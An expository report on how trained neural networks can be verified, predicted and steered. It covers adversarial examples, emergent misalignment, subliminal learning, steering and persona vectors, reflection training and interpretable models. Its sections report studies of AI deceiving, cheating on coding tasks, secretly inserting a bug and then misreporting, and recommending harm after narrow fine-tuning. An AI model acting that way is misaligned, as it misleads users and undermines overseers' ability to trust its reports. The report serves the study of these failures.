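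The sentence classifiers show how far verification is from covering language. A separate, much larger model turned each sentence into a list of numbers. Verification covered only the small network that then sorted these lists into two classes. For each sentence, the task was to prove that the network gives the same answer for every list in a box around those of several rewordings. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

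GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Even a verifier that could handle a model of that size would need a specification of correct behavior to check it against. Proving that a network gives the same label to nearby pictures does not show that the label is right. This partial specification also misses some pictures that look the same to a person, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can greatly change many of its pixel values without anyone noticing.

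### How tiny changes add up

Networks often change their answers when a picture changes very slightly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such an altered picture an *adversarial example*.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic, as Ian Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 brightness values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means "cat". For some photograph the total is 1.5. Now let every value change by 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. If every change happens to push the total down, it falls by

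10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

to −0.5, and the unit no longer reports a cat. If the changes are random, as with ordinary camera noise, most of them cancel out. Their typical combined effect is then only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02

which is a hundred times smaller. A network can therefore cope with every noisy photograph in a test and still fail on a pattern of changes that is no larger at any point. With only 100 inputs, the same coordinated changes would move the total by just 0.02, so this weakness comes partly from having so many inputs.

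A picture altered to mislead one network often misleads others too, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on patterns that do help tell cats from dogs but are easily disturbed and make no sense to people. Two networks trained on similar photographs would then learn some of the same patterns.

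In one experiment, researchers altered photographs slightly so that a network misidentified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to people. Yet a new network trained only on this collection correctly identified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The slight changes must have carried real information about categories such as cats and dogs.

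They also built a training set without most of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 paper on the philosophical meaning of these results, notes that networks trained on this set were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. The people who originally labelled the photographs had never said that a network should go by shape and ignore faint patterns, because they did not know the patterns existed.

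This explanation does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered pictures that fool a network through real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which work through blind spots in one network's weights. Overlap between features in superposition might cause some of these blind spots.

### Do the same pictures affect people?

People are not completely immune to adversarial pictures, which are made to fool a computer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses a study in which volunteers guessed which label a computer had given to such pictures. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the pictures, but they had been asked to think about how a machine would label them, and some of the pictures were visibly strange.

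In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, mostly at Google, ran a more direct test. They showed people two slightly altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even though neither showed one. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Human vision therefore seems to respond weakly to some of the same patterns as the network, though people cannot report them. A slight preference in a forced choice is still a much weaker effect than calling a panda a gibbon, as a network did in Goodfellow's best-known example.

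Training can make networks much less vulnerable, but they become less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks trained to resist such changes with the best ordinary ones. "Under attack" here means the share of pictures that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of attempts to mislead it, with a limit on how much each value may change:

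| Pictures | Best ordinary network | Most resistant network, unaltered pictures | Most resistant network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (limit 8/255) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet (limit 4/255) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest of the 186 networks dates from 2024, so unpublished or more recent ones may do better. The best ordinary networks also often have a different design, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

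These figures come from tests, and a cleverer attack might lower them. The share of pictures for which anyone can prove that the network will answer correctly is much smaller. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained to make such proofs easier, with the same limit of 8/255. It labelled 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, but a verifier could guarantee the right answer for only 35%.

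### Trained on insecure code

Language models can also learn things from their examples that nobody intended to teach. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a finished commercial model, a little further (*fine-tuning*) on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The researchers classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some of these recommended that AI enslave people. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

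*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which models did not change in this way after being fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The requested code was just as insecure, but supplying it deceived no one. So the models that did change seem to have learned less from the code itself than from what it implied about the assistant writing it.

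Someone who inspected the training data would have found only requests for code, answered with bad code. Edward Turner and colleagues wrote later in 2025 that experts surveyed before the results came out had found them highly unexpected.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it also occurs when models are trained on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance. After being trained to give wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The fine-tuning also affected a version of the model that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it was not merely undoing safety training.

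*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the original comparison with four models, including the much newer Qwen3.5. The study compared each model before fine-tuning with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code, using 30 answers to each of the eight original questions. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models.

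Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder to find which of 2.1 million features became more active after the bad training. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned too. This suggests the model had learned from its original training text to represent characters who behave badly, and that the fine-tuning made it act more like one.

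Another experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model using only a score for each answer, with higher scores for wrong advice. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though a score contains far less information than a written example. The researchers inferred that the model already had the necessary representation, so a simple signal was enough to bring it out.

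This case resembles the faint patterns in photographs. The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave like someone who harms the people he works for". Nobody wrote down what the model was supposed to learn, so nothing in the examples rules out the broader lesson.

Now that researchers know about the effect, they have begun to predict parts of it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly across questions. They could predict a model's scores on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training questions and unrelated test questions in partly the same directions, which helps to explain why narrow training has broad effects. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona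 feature sometimes gave a warning before misaligned answers appeared in tests. But such a warning depends on knowing which feature to watch, and the researchers found this one by studying models that had already become misaligned.

### A fondness for owls, passed on in numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not simply numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

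Teachers could pass on worse traits in the same way. When a teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code, students trained on its numbers sometimes gave misaligned answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers do not contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. A toy model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows what may happen instead. It has two outputs:

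numbers = *a* + 3*b*
owls = 2*a* + *b*

The teacher and student both start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so the numbers output is 4 and the owls output is 3. Suppose that training the teacher to favor owls changes its weights to *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.1. Its owls output rises to 3.5, and its numbers output also rises, to 4.5, because both depend on the same weights.

The student now trains only on the numbers. It falls short by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the training rule from the start of this report adds 0.05 to *a* and three times as much to *b*, so the weights become 1.05 and 1.15. The student's numbers output is now exactly 4.5, and its owls output has risen from 3 to

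(2 × 1.05) + 1.15 = 3.25

The student's owls output has moved halfway towards the teacher's, although nothing about owls was in the student's training data. If that output had instead been 2*a* − *b*, the same training would have lowered it from 1 to 0.95. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for a single small training step when teacher and student start with the same weights.

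Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that it has been found reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in small open models from Alibaba and Google. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of added ones. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training all the weights.

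But the researchers could examine only open models, because OpenAI does not publish details of how its fine-tuning service works. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes that service as adjusting all the weights. If that description is correct, LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in OpenAI's models. In either case, reading the training data would not have revealed the problem, because a list of three-digit numbers looks harmless and is harmless to a different model.

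### Predicting without looking inside

None of this means that trained networks are unpredictable in general. Their average performance can be surprisingly regular. A language model's prediction error tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. Suppose that each tenfold increase multiplies the avoidable part of the error by 0.89. If a small model has an avoidable error of 1, models with 10 and 100 times the computing power should have 0.89 and 0.79. Extending the curve to a million times the power gives

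0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5

before anyone has built the large model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error in this way from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models with up to a thousandth.

The method is limited because a smooth curve for the average error does not show which abilities will appear, or when. The same report gives an example from a task that tests whether a model can judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

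People also predict one another every day without knowing how brains work. A bus passenger can expect the driver to stop at a red light without knowing how his visual cortex recognises it. She can expect this because he has passed a test, has driven for years, wants to get home safely, and sees much as she does. If fog makes the road hard for her to see, she can expect it to be hard for him too.

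This also works to some extent for language models, because they learned from human writing. A user who politely asks for a recipe can expect to get one. People can also predict a machine's behavior from its record alone, as with the self-driving car whose failures depended on how winding the road was.

Both ways of predicting are less reliable in unusual situations. The passenger's confidence in fog depends on the driver being like her, even if neither of them has met such thick fog before. A network that agrees with people on thousands of ordinary photographs may have relied partly on patterns they cannot see, so its agreement is weak evidence that it will agree with them on a picture in which those patterns have changed. Similarly, most people would not expect a colleague to start praising tyranny after a week of writing careless code.

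Rare failures are hard to predict from a record even when nothing new happens. Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 cases on average. The chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, that is reasonable evidence that its true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. Showing in the same way that it fails less than once in a million cases would take about 3 million faultless tests. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a system that answered 100 million questions a day would fail about 100 times daily. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble the cases that come later. That assumption fails if someone is trying to mislead the system, or if a developer has fine-tuned it since the tests.

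A computer could check 3 million answers from a sorting program against the one-line specification in seconds. A language model's answers each need to be judged, and people are too slow to judge millions, so researchers often use another language model. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers in their tests of misalignment, though they also read a sample of the worst ones themselves. The grader's instructions were in ordinary English, and how it applied them depended on weights that nobody could fully understand either.

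## How well can trained networks be steered?

A programmer can correct a rule in a program without changing anything else. If a translation program lists a playpen as 100 centimetres long and its true length is 120, she can change that number and search for every rule that uses it. In a trained network, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so a change meant for one may affect others.

The two-weight model from the discussion of owls shows the difficulty. Its outputs were *a* + 3*b* for numbers and 2*a* + *b* for owls, with both weights starting at 1. An engineer wants to raise the numbers output from 4 to 4.5. The usual training rule would raise the owls output too, but she can avoid this by lowering *a* to 0.9 and raising *b* to 1.2:

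numbers = 0.9 + (3 × 1.2) = 4.5
owls = (2 × 0.9) + 1.2 = 3

She can do this only because she knows that the owls output exists and has a formula for it. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a full list of the behaviours that should stay the same. Developers make a change and then test for the side effects they have thought of.

### Instructions, examples and preferences

The simplest way to steer a trained language model is to put an instruction in the prompt, which changes no weights. The model turns the instruction into activations, which it uses through attention as it produces each later word. Models follow instructions because developers trained them to, so this behaviour is also learned and has no exact specification.

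An instruction can control what a model writes without controlling what happens inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several tests of forbidden topics. In one, which used 40 concepts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to ignore a concept while copying a sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly every time, but the concept appeared in its J-space (the representations it is ready to put into words) in nearly every trial.

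Training goes deeper, because it changes the weights. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, which makes the words in those answers more likely. They can also train it on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A common formula turns the scores into the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

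1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. When people do prefer A, training widens the gap between the scores. Developers then adjust the language model so it produces high-scoring answers more often.

Preference training suits tasks that have no specification, since people only have to say which answer is better. But what the model learns may not extend to situations unlike its training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training then made it behave well in tests resembling ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. Gurnee and colleagues later gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests. As it began to answer, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared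 in its J-space. Safety training had made these words less common but had not eliminated them.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the network runs. In its simplest form, the formula is

new *h* = *h* + α*w*

where *h* is the activation at some layer, *w* is a direction that stands for a concept or trait, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

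One way to find *w* is to subtract the average activations for one kind of answer from the average for another. Suppose a layer has two units. Two flattering answers produce the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average (4, 5), and two candid answers produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the candid average from the flattering one gives (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives *w* = (0.6, 0.8).

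Now let the model's activation be (2, 3). Its flattery score is (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) = 3.6. With α = −3, the new activation is

(2, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.6)

and the flattery score falls to 0.6. But suppose the network represents politeness by the direction (0, 1). Politeness then falls from 3 to 0.6 as well, because the two directions overlap. A trait with a direction at right angles to flattery, such as (0.8, −0.6), keeps exactly the same score. Since networks store many features in superposition, some overlap is hard to avoid.

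An average can also hide disagreement between the examples. Here, each flattering answer differs from its candid partner by (3, 4). Differences of (6, 0) and (0, 8) would have the same average, although neither points in that direction. Researchers can measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between each difference and the average, which is 1 if they point the same way. The mean cosine is 1 when every difference is (3, 4), and 0.7 when the differences are (6, 0) and (0, 8). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering tended to be more reliable when the examples agreed in direction.

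How well steering works also depends on when researchers record the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the source of the vector, on three models, and found that success changed substantially. The best vectors came from activations recorded when the model was about to produce the behaviour. Vectors from text that merely contained the behaviour worked less well.

### Steering compared with simply asking

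Steering did poorly in the most cited comparison of these methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 500 concepts, using two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model had to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and fluency.

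The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, for example, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the requests and reported its score on the other half.

They also tested how well most of the methods could *detect* a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that does not, so guessing would give 0.5:

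| Method | Detecting a concept (0 to 1) | Producing it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (best method) | not tested | 0.74 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Even prompting earned less than half of the possible points, though it scored higher on the larger model, at about 1.07. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction can reliably indicate that a concept is present even if the network doesn't use that direction to produce the concept, so success at interpretation does not guarantee control. With every method, stronger steering also made the network worse at following the request.

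Some of these scores underestimated how well networks can be steered. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels for the autoencoder features were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning. This makes the features useful for control, but loses part of their original appeal, which was that they required no labelled examples.

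In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a plausible reason why prompts work better than steering. They found that a prompt strongly changes the activations at some words and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every word. They trained small models to predict the right steering strength at each word by imitating a prompt's effect. Their method beat earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

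*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers personality, sentiment and features of language, finds that steering can match or beat prompting at the coarsest of three levels of control but falls well behind at the two finer levels. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites several studies in which steering vectors became unreliable when the prompts changed, or worked differently from model to model. For most purposes, then, prompting is the better choice.

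### Watching and limiting changes of character

Steering is more useful where a prompt may not be enough, as when fine-tuning unintentionally changes a model's character. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A program has the model answer questions with and without the trait, then takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) built such vectors for another model using 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, or 100 answers per trait.

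Developers can use the vector to measure changes in a model during fine-tuning. If the model's activations shift along the vector for sycophancy, its answers will probably become more sycophantic. Developers can then subtract the vector whenever the model runs, but Chen and colleagues found that doing so could lower the model's general ability.

In their alternative, *preventative steering*, developers add the unwanted trait's vector during training. Suppose a model's flattery score is 2, and the training examples contain flattering answers that match a score of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise the score by 3. If developers add 3 units of the flattery vector during training, the score is already 5, so training doesn't change that part of the model's behaviour. They remove the vector after training, and the score returns to 2. Real training is messier than this, but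 Chen and colleagues found that the method preserved ability better than subtracting the vector afterwards.

They did not test whether the resulting models still refused harmful requests, as *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out. This is a serious gap, because other researchers have found that steering aimed at one behaviour can weaken refusal even when it changes that behaviour as intended. An engineer who checked only for flattery and general knowledge would miss the weakened refusal.

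A vector can also change a trait it was not built for. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers steered two models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. At best, these vectors achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in one model and 98% in the other. The steered models made no extra errors on a set of 16 facts, but the researchers did not test general ability.

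A gentler form of steering changes a model's activations only when they cross a threshold. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method called *activation capping*, which uses a direction that distinguishes the model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. If an activation's score along that direction falls below a floor, the method raises it to the floor. With a floor of 2, a score of 1.2 becomes 2 and a score of 3 does not change. The researchers set the floor so that a quarter of 912,000 sample answers scored below it. They had to apply the method at several layers at once to get a useful effect.

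But floors measured in English do not carry over to other languages, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). If a model's activations during normal behavior in another language lie below the English floor, capping will alter them.

### Training on a reflection that nobody asks for

Gurnee and colleagues tried a stranger method, *counterfactual reflection training*. If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, then changing how it would respond if asked about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks.

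Researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, stopped each one at a random point, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" In some tasks the model had already done something wrong, in others it might have been about to, and the rest were chosen at random.

To get suitable answers, the researchers showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and told it to write two to four paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task. Then they deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the same reflection from the task and the question alone. They trained it only on the words of the reflection, so it never practised finishing a task more honestly.

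The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one by editing the code. The model had to continue each transcript with a short progress report. The other test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk so that he would pay a larger fee. A user then asked an innocent question. A language model graded five answers per case from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive).

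After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model had written anything. To find out whether these mattered, the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second, from both the original and the trained model:

| | Original model | Trained model | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
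|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, nearly all of the improvement depended on those vectors. Training had opened a gap of 0.18 between the two models, and removing the vectors reduced it to 0.03. The second test gives weaker support. With the vectors removed from both models, the trained model was still ahead by 0.25, about three quarters of its original lead of 0.33. Its score worsened by more than half of that original lead, from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original model also got worse. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect may depend on words outside their list or on changes that their lens does not detect.

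The model learned to answer one kind of question, and it behaved better even when nobody asked that question. In emergent misalignment, training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere. Here the researchers used a similar effect to improve the model's behaviour.

However, they tested only the honesty of one fairly small model. In their account of the experiment, they do not say whether the training affected general ability or made the model too ready to disclose things it should keep private. They also do not compare these reflections with reflections on an unrelated subject, or with an equal amount of ordinary training on honest answers. Without those comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the unusual method rather than from ten thousand passages about good conduct. Neel Nanda, whose commentary appeared alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, called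 the technique "very cool" but thought that many theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

### Does control reach automatic processing?

Reflection training seems to work at least partly through concepts that a model can put into words. If every method of control depended on such concepts, much of a network could not be controlled. Edits to the J-space have this limit, since they did not affect the model's fluent Spanish or its line breaks.

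Other methods can control processes that a network cannot report. Researchers changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums by suppressing the feature for "6 plus 9", and wrote working curve detectors by hand. Both required working out the mechanism first, which is feasible only for small parts of a network. Ordinary training can also change automatic processing, and it does not require this knowledge. The model learned to write Spanish and break lines this way.

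It is harder to tell whether persona vectors act on reportable concepts or on automatic processing. Researchers compute them from whole activations, so they may affect both, and scores for written answers cannot show which of the two changed the answers.

Reflection training, like edits to the J-space, would probably have little effect on fluent grammar or line breaks, but no experiment has tested this. More worryingly, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad behaviour might become automatic if training reinforces it often enough, and then no longer pass through the J-space. Reflection training might then produce a model that talks very well about honesty but still behaves badly. Nobody has tested this either. An experiment could train a model to deceive in one narrow way until removing the related J-space vectors no longer affected the deception, and then check whether reflection training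 still reduced it.

People who train one another have no better access to the mechanism than people who train networks. A singing teacher may tell a pupil to imagine the start of a yawn, and the pupil's throat opens, though neither could list the muscles involved. Polanyi described people who learned to stop a noise with a twitch they could not feel, without knowing what they were practising. Neither the trainer nor the learner therefore has to understand the process that training changes.

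What people say can also differ from what their bodies do. Dehaene and colleagues mention evidence that a visual illusion can change what people report seeing without necessarily changing how they move their hands. A driver may explain correctly how to brake on ice and still stamp on the pedal, which is why driving examiners watch people drive. By analogy, developers should judge reflection training by what a model does in many kinds of task, and give little weight to how good its reflections sound.

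The analogy between training a network and teaching a person has limits. Driving instructors have taught millions of people with similar brains and know the common mistakes, whereas developers often apply a new training method to a new kind of network. But unlike a singing teacher, developers can keep a copy of the old weights and go back to it if they notice in time that training has made the model worse.

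## Can AI be built with less opaque processing?

Restoring an old copy of a network does not make it easier to read, so some researchers want to change the design to let people read more of the system or to make less depend on the part they can't read.

### A learned model with three rules

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to using black boxes for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, even if a second program explains them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead.

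Her main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It takes in more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of them, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

A program called CORELS learned a much shorter model from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
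- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, the two models were about equally accurate on the Florida data.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest total of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose a list of three rules is wrong for 35% of people and a list of ten is wrong for 33%. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.38 and 0.43, so CORELS prefers the short list.

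CORELS learns from examples, yet anyone can read the three rules it produces, so learning does not always lead to an opaque system. Unlike AlexNet's weights, these rules refer to age, sex and criminal record, which people already understand. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it.

She also suspects that simple, accurate models exist for many problems. Many models usually fit limited data about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. This argument is plausible for tables of meaningful facts, but it gives little reason to expect a short rule about pixels, since a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph and in any light.

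For photographs, Rudin recommends a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, this *prototype network* finds the patches most similar to stored examples of the bird's head, throat and so on, then adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

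But the network measures similarity between activations, and two patches with similar activations may look nothing alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues changed some pixel values by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. The network then matched its stored patch of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, while still naming the right species. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), which tested 15 users, found only 27% of such a network's stored patches fully useful for identifying the class. People can see which patches the network compared, but they have to guess why the activations were similar.

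### Naming the wing and the beak first

A *concept bottleneck model* describes a picture in terms that people chose, then classifies it from that description. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to tell apart 200 species of bird. The first part of the network scores 112 features, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part picks the species from these scores alone.

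Take a small version with two features and three species. Species A has red wings and a curved beak, B has red wings and a straight beak, and C has brown wings and a curved beak. Let *r* be the score for red wings and *c* the score for a curved beak, each between 0 and 1:

| Species | Formula | Network's scores: *r* = 0.9, *c* = 0.4 | Corrected: *r* = 0.9, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *r* + *c* | 1.3 | 1.9 |
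| B | *r* + (1 − *c*) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| C | (1 − *r*) + *c* | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The network picks B. If a birdwatcher can see that the beak is curved, she changes *c* to 1, and the answer becomes A. She does not need to know the species or understand any of the weights in the first part.

Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The error rate was about 24% for models whose two parts they trained separately. On knee X-rays, the best bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Correcting the feature scores usually improved the final answers considerably. When the researchers pasted the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the bottleneck models misidentified about 48% of them, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

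A score can carry information about features other than the one it is named for, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose that species D looks just like A except for its long tail, and that the list has no feature for tails. The first part of the network might score "curved beak" at 0.95 for A and 0.85 for D, because the tail slightly affects the score. The second part can then learn that a beak score above 0.9 means A and a lower one means D. Its answers are right, but they depend on the tail. If the birdwatcher sees that D's beak is clearly curved and corrects the score to 1, the network will wrongly answer A.

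*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case using handwritten digits. The first network scored each image on two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. A second network still used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied with the shape of each digit, and shape is correlated with whether a digit is odd. The first network had been trained before the second, so it was not rewarded for passing on this information.

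Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It may be considerable in the bird data. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the features that people had marked in each photograph. These classifiers identified the right species only 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The human labels contain mistakes, so a classifier using only the named features might exceed 37.5%, but those features alone probably do not explain the bottleneck models' higher accuracy.

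Part of the trouble comes from the training labels. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same features, even where a leaf hid the wing. A network can therefore match all the labels by recognising the species first and then looking up its features, the reverse of the intended order. Saralajew and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting each feature's score depend on only a small patch of the picture. The accuracy of a separate classifier using those scores fell from 72% to 43%, and some scores for the body, wings and tail still depended on the head. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a user study on telling two sparrows apart, for which the researchers kept only photographs in which people could see all the relevant parts.

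*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of probabilities, so an obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no. Both beak scores in the example would then become 1 and carry no information about the tail, but the model could no longer tell A from D. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of features are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some leakage. It recommends training the model to answer well when people have corrected all its features, so that the extra information does not interfere with corrections. This would help the birdwatcher, but she still could not tell from the scores why the model chose D.

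So the approach suits tasks where experts already decide from an agreed list of features, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis. Nobody has a list long enough for recognising a face.

### Learned perception with explicit reasoning

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI should combine learning with the explicit symbols of older programs. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed systems that perceive a situation, keep an explicit model of it and reason with that model. One of his examples is a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it typically answers 1110, because the correct last digit was always 0 in training. The usual training rule also changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights attached to the last input digit never changed. A program with the rule "copy each digit" avoids this mistake because the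 rule applies to any digit in any place.

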